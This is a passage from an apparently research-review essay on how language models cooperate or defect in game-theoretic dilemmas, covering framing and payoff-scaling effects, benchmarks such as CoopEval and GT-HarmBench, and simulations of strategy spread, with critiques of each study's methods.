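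In ten-round games, GPT-4o cooperated at first as a developer or regulator but less over time, and as a user it showed little trust throughout. Mistral's cooperation dipped and then recovered. The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a strict regulator or a risk-averse user. With low enforcement costs and conditional trust, most of these games ended in distrust and defection for both models, although GPT-4o had been more trusting without personalities.

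Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models combine the payoffs with attitudes absorbed from their training data, such as public distrust of AI companies. They present this as a hypothesis, which the experiment does not test. A simpler possibility is that the models misread the payoff table, which has three players and eight outcomes. A few comprehension questions would have checked this. Buscemi and colleagues also offer the results as guidance for designing regulation, but two models draw opposite conclusions from the same policy, so the results are too inconsistent for that use. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle the payoffs better.

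*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies over 40 monthly rounds. Each company divides its budget between research, safety and product development. Language models make the decisions for the companies, four kinds of investor and a regulator, while fixed rules control the media and 51 groups of customers. Spending on safety can help a company keep its customers, because it makes harmful incidents less likely and such incidents can drive customers away. In the two-player race, by contrast, a player who chooses Safe immediately gives up points and progress in return for a lower risk later.

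In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the simulated companies spent about 10% to 44% of their budgets on safety, and their ranking on safety spending changed repeatedly. The market leader lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical incident. The run shows how competition and safety could interact, but a single run can't establish what the model generally does. The researchers call the simulation a way to generate hypotheses and don't treat the run as a prediction.

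Their main experiments tested whether keeping benchmark questions private makes test scores a better guide to customer satisfaction. They ran these experiments both with language models and with simple programmed rules making the decisions. The effect had the same direction in both versions for 12 of 13 benchmarks, which suggests that the simulation's structure produced most of the result. That is reassuring for a study of benchmarks, but it means the result is only weak evidence about the models' own tendencies.

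The same check, replacing the model with a simple rule, would be useful in any simulated race because it shows whether the model's choices matter. Dave and colleagues found one case where those choices did matter. In a small side comparison, language models and programmed rules pushed market concentration in opposite directions.

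## Does the same game, told differently, get the same play?

Models often play the same game differently when it is told differently. Researchers have changed the story around a game, the labels on its moves, the size of its numbers and the language of the prompt, while keeping the incentives fixed. Each change shifted the cooperation rate of at least some models, and one change of story raised GPT-4's rate from 0% to 99%. A player who cared only about its own points would ignore all of these changes. It is less clear whether a model should ignore them, because a player can also learn from a story who its partner is, what others expect and who else might get hurt.

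### Rivals, friends and allies

Lorè and Heydari's experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how large the effect of a story can be. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, took two of its five stories and read the cooperation rates off the published charts. One story is a business meeting between chief executives, and the other is a conversation between friends who want a compromise. The table gives the business rate, then the friends rate:

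| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Chicken | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Harmony game | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

In the business story, GPT-4's cooperation depended heavily on the payoffs. In the story about friends, it cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. That is reasonable for a player who gives a friend's points as much weight as its own, but odd for one who wants only its own points. The friends in the story also want a compromise, which comes close to telling the model to cooperate.

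Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues turn such differences into a robustness score, where 1 means the model plays identically under both stories. GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 0.967. In harmony games, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19% of them in the business story. Its play changed little between stories partly because it responded weakly to everything, including the payoffs. The average rise in cooperation was 44 percentage points, or 31 after the researchers reduced every effect by an arbitrary 30% as a precaution.

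In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 short stories for each combination of topic, setting (real or imaginary) and relationship between the players. Each story was meant to be a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs described in words. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral partners 61% and with enemies 44%. Llama's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%.

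GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time on average in both real and imaginary settings, but the difference was much larger in some scenarios. Between allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. Choices also varied just as much when a model wrote that it was facing a prisoner's dilemma as when it didn't.

These stories may not all have kept the incentives fixed. In one, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose strict or flexible loan terms. If both are strict, they achieve moderate success, and if only one is flexible, it makes a short-term gain in reputation or influence. A reader could easily prefer the shared success to the short-term gain. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which even a selfish player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates. Some of the differences in play between topics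 may therefore be due to different incentives.

### Adding a moral reason

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, made the moral content of the story explicit. Nine models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games against a partner who always cooperated or always defected. The games came in a neutral version and three story versions. In the stories, business partners who had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully could misreport them, rival AI companies could violate users' privacy, and makers of a household cleaner could save money by harming the environment.

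All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

A player who cared only about its own payoffs would have no reason to play differently when the story changes. But the payoffs leave out the customers whose privacy is at stake, and the prompts didn't tell the models to maximise anything. So a model that cooperated more in this version was not disobeying its instructions or misreading the game.

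Most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story. Breaking the contract hurts only the partner, so we would expect the reverse if the models had mainly been weighing harm to outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treat business partners better than competitors. But the contract story is also the only one with a signed promise, so the experiment can't distinguish loyalty to a partner from keeping a promise.

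As a control, the researchers in the same study reworded two of the set-ups three times each without changing their content, and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on them. Cooperation changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points, compared with the 48-point rise for GPT-4o between the neutral and moral versions. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was responding to what the stories meant, although the control covered only two set-ups and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated so rarely that its rate could not have fallen much.

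### Showing the numbers

In the GT-HarmBench benchmark, Cobben and colleagues kept the story the same and varied whether the model also saw the payoffs. They matched catalogued AI risks to classic games and had GPT-5.1 write a scenario for each match, with a first-person account for each player, names for the two moves, and payoffs between −10 and 10. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice.

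GPT-5.1 then graded the scenarios for realism and fit with the intended game. The researchers kept the 1,535 of 1,816 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. Having one model both write and grade the scenarios is a weak check, but a program confirmed that 99.7% of them had payoffs in the right order. Two people also sorted 30 scenarios by type of game using only the text, and agreed with each other on 26.

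The researchers score each scenario by asking the model for one move as each player and looking up the resulting pair. In the weapons example, the pair counts as socially optimal if both moves are to limit, because that gives the highest combined payoff. It counts as a Nash equilibrium if both moves are to accelerate, and as neither if the moves differ.

Across 15 models, 61% of the outcomes were socially optimal. In the prisoner's dilemmas the average was 47%, with individual models ranging from 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) to 98% (Claude Opus 4.5).

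The researchers then added the numbers to the same stories. In prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken, the share of socially optimal outcomes fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models, and equilibrium play rose by 7.7 points. The drop came mainly from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, which each lost 15 to 30 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok's share of socially optimal outcomes rose.

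Whether exact payoffs should affect play depends on the game. A player that cares only about its own payoff defects in any prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't need the exact figures. They are useful in chicken, where the best move depends on how likely the rival is to swerve and how bad a crash would be. The published average combines the two games, so some of the shift could be sensible.

Removing the story had a larger effect than adding the numbers. When models saw only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 91.2% of outcomes were equilibria. With the stories and no numbers, at most about 53% were, since 47% of outcomes were mutual cooperation, which isn't an equilibrium in these games.

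Cobben and colleagues think explicit payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. As evidence, they report that four models' written reasoning mentioned payoff maximisation more often before bad outcomes, and collective welfare more often before good ones. But the four include Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which reached mutual cooperation in 98% and 8% of prisoner's dilemmas respectively, so the comparison may mostly reflect differences between models. A stronger test would compare one model's reasoning about the same scenario with and without explicit payoffs.

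### The words "cooperate" and "defect"

Renaming the moves leaves nothing for a payoff-only player to respond to. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, removed familiar features of the prisoner's dilemma one at a time. Four open models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves and answered with a move and no reasoning. These are the cooperation rates:

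| Version | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium no longer stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Name also removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" as labels | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated in every round of the first version, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. When "Cooperate" and "Defect" were changed to "Circle" and "Square", their play became mixed and varied between runs. The smallest model defected when the prompt named the game and cooperated much more when it didn't, so it may have learned "defect" as the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma.

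A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers also used a method called the logit lens to estimate which answer each model would give if it stopped after each layer. In Llama-3 8B, "Defect" was the more likely answer in the early and middle layers. The estimated probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end, before falling to 39% at the last layer. Llama-3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B showed the same late rise but finished at 82% and 59%, respectively. In Llama-3 8B, the rise disappeared when the choices were labelled "Circle" and "Square".

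Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could also move the 8B model's probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to 92.5% by fixing the value of one component of its internal activity in one layer. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens because it comes from an intervention. However, when they extracted the component again from new prompts, they got a different one with much less control over the choice, so it is unclear how to find an effective component in another model.

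Their tests with neutral labels count against their broader conclusion that the models are competent but certain words trigger a mechanism that suppresses equilibrium play. The models showed little competence even without those words. In 48 randomly generated games, play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5 72B, 17% for Qwen2.5 32B, 8% for Llama-3 8B and none for Llama-3 70B.

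The internal measurements also fit behaviour less well than the paper states. It reports that the measurements rank three models in the same order as their cooperation rates under step-by-step reasoning. But its results table shows that Llama-3 70B, which had the highest internal measurement, defected almost every time when it reasoned. The finding of near-total cooperation among the larger models therefore applies to immediate answers.

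Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, set the words directly against the payoffs. In the standard version, two players who cooperate get one year in prison each and two who defect get three. In the swapped version, two who "defect" get one year each, two who "cooperate" get three, and the other outcomes swap too. A model that decides by the payoffs must swap its words as well, whether it is selfish or cooperative. The table shows how often each model chose "defect", or the neutral letter that replaced it, in the first round, with standard and then swapped payoffs:

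| Wording | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, no reasoning | Mistral Nemo, reasoning | Mistral Nemo, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Name removed | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| Letters X and Y | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model ever adjusted. Both sometimes wrote that tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, then chose "cooperate" without checking what that option now did. When the options were labelled with neutral letters, both mostly followed the payoffs. Reasoning seemed to make GPT-4o worse at adjusting when only the game's name was missing, but Ong ran each condition just 20 times, so this may be chance. The neutral version also replaced prison years with lost dollars, so the letters may not explain all of the difference.

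The order of the options can also affect how models play, and responding to it isn't always a mistake. In GT-HarmBench's coordination games, where both players need to choose the same option, the success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the order. Choosing the first option is a good way to match a partner unless the partner may see the list in a different order.

### Small stakes, large stakes and other languages

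Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number leaves the best replies and the equilibria unchanged, so game theory predicts no effect on play. Huynh and colleagues had rescaled payoffs in an earlier experiment, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to ten scales and five languages. Five models played 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000, and instructed each player to minimise its total penalty.

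Each player also had a persona prompt, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns below show how much more often, in percentage points, a model cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one. "Small" covers the two scales at which no penalty exceeds 1.

| Model | Cooperation across scales | Persona effect, small | Persona effect, larger |
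|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok mostly defected at the smallest scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. The other four models' play changed less, and not always in the same direction, so an average over all five would hide much of the effect.

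At small scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. As the numbers grew, this effect reversed in Claude and Gemini and roughly disappeared in GPT-5.4 Nano, but it held in Qwen and Grok at every scale.

A player could reasonably react to scale if it disliked betraying its partner as much as, say, 1 point of penalty. It would cooperate when penalties are multiplied by 0.1, because defecting saves only 0.2 or 0.4 points a round, and defect when they are multiplied by 10, because defecting then saves 20 or 40. Such a player would cooperate less as the penalties grew, and it wouldn't cooperate more when told to be selfish. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano instead cooperated more as the penalties grew.

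A simple misreading would explain the reversed personas better. If a model takes the penalties for rewards, two players who choose Option A, the defecting move, seem to win 6 each, while two who choose Option B seem to win only 2 each. But whatever the partner does, B appears to earn a player more. A selfish player would therefore choose B, which the researchers count as cooperation, and a cooperative player would choose A. Models might also take "cooperative" to describe a suspect who cooperates with the police. Han and colleagues verified that their program recorded the payoffs correctly but didn't test whether the models understood the dilemma. Restating the penalties as rewards would be an easy way to check.

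The most cooperative language differed between models, and scale mattered most in English for four of the five. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then asked the player to maximise a reward. A model could easily misread those penalties as rewards, so differences between languages may reflect faulty wording. The wording can't explain everything, though. Qwen's persona effect of −91.1 points is an average over all five languages, and it could not be that large unless the effect was also strongly reversed in English, French and Vietnamese.

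### When play ought to change

A model that ignored its prompt entirely would pass every test so far, so it is just as important to see whether play changes when the incentives do. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels. They asked each model 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, rather than running whole games. The answers describe a complete strategy for a player who remembers one round.

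With a prompt that mentioned only "several rounds", Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated except after a partner had exploited it. GPT-4o cooperated only at the start and after mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes cooperated even after a partner had exploited it.

The researchers then stated the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as this chance rose, as theory predicts. Claude kept the same strategy throughout, although another player could do better by exploiting it. Llama switched to grim trigger as soon as the prompt stated any chance of ending. It then kept that strategy, which was reasonable because with these payoffs grim trigger supports cooperation up to a 50% chance of ending. The switch itself is harder to defend, because a 1% chance of ending is hardly different from "several rounds".

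Results were similarly uneven when the cost of cooperating was raised, and no model behaved sensibly in every task. Claude didn't change its strategy until cooperating no longer had any joint benefit. The other models generally cooperated less as the cost rose, with some unexplained reversals.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt had very large effects. "Be a saint" made four of the five models always cooperate, and "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five defect almost always. These sentences give the player a new goal, so its play should change. The original prompt already made total points the reward, but adding "Maximize your own number of points" still made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, which is a poor way to earn points from a partner who reciprocates. Two studies that differ only in whether they include this sentence could therefore reach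 opposite conclusions about the same model.

### People react to the name too

Framing affects people too. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found in 2004 that how often people cooperated in the same prisoner's dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market. Someone who cared only about money would defect under both names. But many people cooperate if they expect others to, and a name that suggests a community may raise that expectation for both players, since each knows the other has seen it.

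So a model's reaction to a story doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, but models may still react differently from people. Han and colleagues point out that changing the stakes usually has modest effects on people, mostly when the sums are large compared with their income, and that these effects tend to go in one direction within a game. The models' largest changes came at or below ordinary scales and went in different directions. None of these experiments had people and models play the same set of reworded games, which a direct comparison would need.

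### Error or information?

If a model has an underlying level of cooperativeness and the wording of a game adds only small, random measurement error, testers can estimate that level by averaging over many wordings. This works badly for GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma, because its cooperation rate is 0% with business rivals and 99% with friends, and the average of about 50% describes neither case.

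The other reading is that the model is using information in the game's framing. A person can be consistent while being generous to friends and tough on competitors, and most people would think less of someone who treated a signed contract and an abstract table of points alike. If a model behaves this way, its stable tendency is a rule for what to choose in each situation, and a tester has to vary the situation to find that rule.

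Neutral labels, units and paraphrases give the clearest test between the two readings, because they tell the player nothing new about the situation and any effect they have is error. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 passed the paraphrase test, but GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo failed Ong's swap of words and payoffs, and the units affected the play of all five models in the scaling study. The story effects in the AI race game also look more like error, since they depended on which letter stood for Safe. The information reading can't explain these results, but it remains plausible for friends, allies and contracts, where the models mostly moved in the direction that ordinary norms would suggest.

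To test it there, researchers could change one relevant fact and keep the rest of the story the same. In the privacy story, for example, they could vary how many users the violation harms. A model that responds to the amount of harm should cooperate more when a million people are affected than when ten are, while a model that responds only to the word "privacy" would cooperate equally in both cases. Researchers could also keep the friendly story but swap the payoffs, as Ong did with the labels, so that the kind-sounding move leaves both friends worse off. A model that responds to the effect on its friend should then stop choosing that move.

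## Does cooperation survive new partners, larger groups and different rules?

Language models cooperate far more when the rules reward it. In a benchmark from April 2026, six models captured on average 7% of the possible gain from cooperating in one-shot dilemmas, and 80% once they could sign binding contracts. New partners and larger groups make cooperation harder to sustain, because a player may have no way to respond to whoever defected against it. A model that cooperates perfectly with its own copies can then lose badly to other models, and if users switch to whichever model earns the most, they will stop using it.

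### Four mechanisms in one dilemma

*CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2 and the other gets the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other by a dollar until both charge $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business while its owner decides whether to share the returns.

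In one-shot play, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. But the prompt told every model to maximise its own points, and Pal and colleagues had found that a similar sentence was enough to make three models defect almost constantly. The near-universal defection therefore shows how models follow a selfish instruction, but is weak evidence of what they would do without one.

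Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

In the repeated game, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, steady cooperation earns an average of 10 points, while steady defection earns an average of 7.

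Under the reputation mechanism, each player gets a new partner every round and sees what that partner did in its last three rounds. A player who cheats can't expect the victim to retaliate, so later partners have to punish the cheating. They have to tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat, so one version also shows them the records of the partner's earlier partners.

Mediation lets players hand their move to a program whose rules everyone knows. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, because it earns 2 points instead of 1 if the partner also delegates and the same as defecting if the partner doesn't.

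A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 2. If only one cooperates, that player's payoff rises from 0 to 2 and the defector's falls from 3 to 1. Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied if the players chose to use it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested players can sustain full cooperation under all four mechanisms, although universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

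| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, wider records | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
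| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

These scores measure points rather than cooperation rates, so a model can score high by exploiting others or low by being exploited. Gemini's scores above 1 under contracts mean that it received more from its partners than it would have under mutual cooperation. Claude's 0.56 comes mostly from the public goods game, where it ended up with less than if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. The 0.56 average is very uncertain because each combination of players was run only three times.

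### Why contracts work between strangers

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each has a reason to cooperate now because the other can retaliate later. When partners change every round, that reason disappears unless strangers read each other's records and act on them, and the models did this poorly. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. They also did better in games with reputation when another round was less likely, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

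A contract needs none of this because it changes the payoff of the current move, so two players who will never meet again have as much reason to honour it as two old partners. One competent proposal is also enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made a player's payoff from contributing at least as high as from free-riding, whatever the others did.

However, the experiment assumed perfect enforcement, with the program moving the points automatically. Real agents would need someone to verify what each party did and collect the payment. The assumption makes a contract more powerful than the other three tools and partly explains its higher score.

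The averages also hide large differences between games. The published payoffs for each game, put on the same scale, are as follows:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, wider records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
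| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Repetition beat contracts in the trust game and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. It did much worse in the public goods game, where punishing one free-rider also hurts the third player. Reputation worked fairly well in the trust game and hardly at all in the traveller's dilemma. In a stag hunt that the researchers ran as a check, reputation was the best mechanism, averaging 4.96 points out of 5, compared with 4.33 for contracts. So the models can use records in some games, and a ranking of mechanisms from one dilemma may not hold in another.

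### Old partners and strangers

People cooperate much less when their partners change. In the human data used by *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the cooperation rate over 100 rounds was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Most of the small open models in that October 2026 comparison did not show a similar drop. Phi Mini's cooperation rate rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones, and Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated more with changing partners. Gemma 7B's rate fell slightly, from 93% to 88%, and Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions.

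This is weak evidence about any one model. Each played a single 100-round game per condition, so Gemma's drop amounts to five choices. The shuffled condition also changed two things at once. Models were told in the prompt that their partner would change, and they played against an agent without memory, which couldn't reciprocate.

Qwen cooperated every time and earned 300 points in each condition, compared with human averages of 212 and 157. It scored this high because its partner also cooperated every time. The same policy would have earned nothing against a partner who always defected.

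Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters play 30-round games against the same two kinds of partner as in de Melo and colleagues' experiment, generous and extortionate. The extortionate partners cooperated only some of the time after the model cooperated, and never after it defected. The middle column shows how much more often each model cooperated with the generous partners, and the last column shows how far its cooperation fell after a betrayal, compared with after mutual cooperation:

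| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Fall after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that ordinary models show "passive compliance" and can be exploited, while reasoning models pursue immediate payoffs. Olmo doesn't fit this split, because it is a reasoning model but barely distinguished between partners. The models that Singh and colleagues tested adapted within a few rounds when a partner switched strategy, so not all language models are insensitive to their partners.

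A bigger problem with treating a large difference between partners as the better result is that it can conflict with the models' instructions, which were to maximise their total score. The partners' published probabilities imply that a model that always cooperates with the strongest extortioner can expect about 55 points over 30 rounds, while one that always defects gets 30. Against the most generous partner, the totals are 90 and about 69. Always cooperating therefore earns more than always defecting against both partners, yet it would score zero in the middle column. People often refuse to be extorted even when refusing costs them money, and a model scores higher on this measure if it does the same.

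Jung and colleagues also added a reminder that the move with the highest immediate payoff may not give the highest total. They had noticed that Qwen3 8B often calculated payoffs for only the current round. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, so Qwen defected. That is correct for one round but leaves out how the partner will respond. With the reminder, Qwen's difference between partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous ones, while Llama's hardly changed.

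The paper's summary table makes the reminder's effect look larger than it was. It compares the three reasoning models' average of 0.29 without the reminder to a score of 0.80 with it, but only Qwen received the reminder, and its score rose by 0.27. The gain still suggests that Qwen had defected partly because it overlooked the future, since the reminder was a single sentence that changed neither the payoffs nor the goal.

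The same models used reputations more sensibly than those in CoopEval. In one-shot games with a stranger, the reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often when the stranger's public record was good than when it was bad, and the ordinary models 37 points more often. Telling the models that future partners would see their move raised cooperation by another 12 points for the reasoning models and 4 for the ordinary ones. SODE gives the model a single reputation score along with the history, while CoopEval gives it a list of past rounds to interpret. This may explain some of the difference, though the models and games differ too.

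### Adding committed cooperators, teammates and rivals

In SODE's group test, each pair among five copies of a model played ten rounds per episode without knowing whom they were facing. In some groups, a persona prompt told two of the five to keep cooperating and forgive occasional defections. Compared with groups that had no committed cooperators, the cooperation rate among the other three rose by 14 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek, barely changed for Olmo, and fell by about 12 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma. Where it fell, the other three may have been exploiting the committed cooperators.

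*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether rivalry between teams strengthens cooperation, as one theory of human evolution proposes. Six copies of a model played in one of three tournaments. In the first, there were no teams and every copy played every other. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other. The third combined these, keeping the teams but having every copy play all the others, including its teammates. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, even in the first round with an unidentified opponent. Cogito 14B was the exception, and was especially cooperative when it faced only rivals.

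The design offers a simpler explanation than rivalry. The prompts told players to seek the highest personal score in the tournament without teams, the highest group score when they faced only rivals, and both in the combined tournament. Two teammates add 6 points to their team's total if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so a player who cares about the group score should cooperate with teammates. In the combined tournament, two of each player's five opponents were teammates, so even an unidentified opponent had a 40% chance of being one. Giving players the same goal in every tournament would show whether competition itself affects cooperation.

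### How a strategy spreads

In the games described so far, the players stayed the same, but in a market, users can switch to a model that earns more. Researchers simulate this switching with payoff-biased imitation, in which users tend to copy whoever earned more, as in the AI race simulation.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates gets 30 points against another cooperator and nothing against a defector. A player who always defects gets 50 against a cooperator and 10 against another defector. In a population split equally between the two, cooperators average 15 points and defectors average 30. Users copy the defectors, which leaves fewer cooperators to exploit, until everyone defects and earns 10 points per game.

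If tit-for-tat replaces the cooperators, it gets 30 points from its own kind and 9 from a defector, an average of 19.5. A defector gets 14 from tit-for-tat and 10 from its own kind, an average of 12. Users now copy tit-for-tat, which would spread even if it started with only 6% of the population. Cooperators and tit-for-tat both always cooperate with their own copies, so self-play can't reveal which of them would survive.

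GPT-4o also did badly in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games. It was the most cooperative of the six models and the only one whose average payoff was lower than if every player had defected. When the researchers simulated users moving to models that earned more, GPT-4o died out and the population's average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts in place, the rules rewarded cooperation instead of selfishness, and the same selection raised the average to 0.99 or more. GPT-4o did badly there too, this time because it often failed to cooperate when cooperation was rewarded. It sometimes worked out that delegating to the mediator was the best move and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

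### Strategies written in advance

Simulating thousands of matches with a model choosing every move would be slow and expensive. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, instead had ChatGPT-4o write complete strategies in plain language and then turn them into computer code. They asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which then played 1,000-round prisoner's dilemmas. With the plainest prompt, the average points per round were:

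| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Aggressive strategies outscored cooperative ones when they played each other (2.09 to 1.55), but cooperative strategies earned more when they played other cooperative strategies. As in a stag hunt, the best reply to either kind is a strategy of the same kind. If we ignore the neutral strategies, these payoffs imply that cooperation spreads once it makes up more than about 22% of the population, and aggression spreads below that. When ChatGPT-4o first criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggression was no longer the best reply to any kind of strategy.

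*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), the full version of that study, follows a population of 12 through a Moran process. At each step, one player gains a copy, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and a randomly chosen player drops out. A type that dies out can't return, and the process ends when only one type remains. In the paper's example, the population starts with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, and after 29 steps only aggressive players are left.

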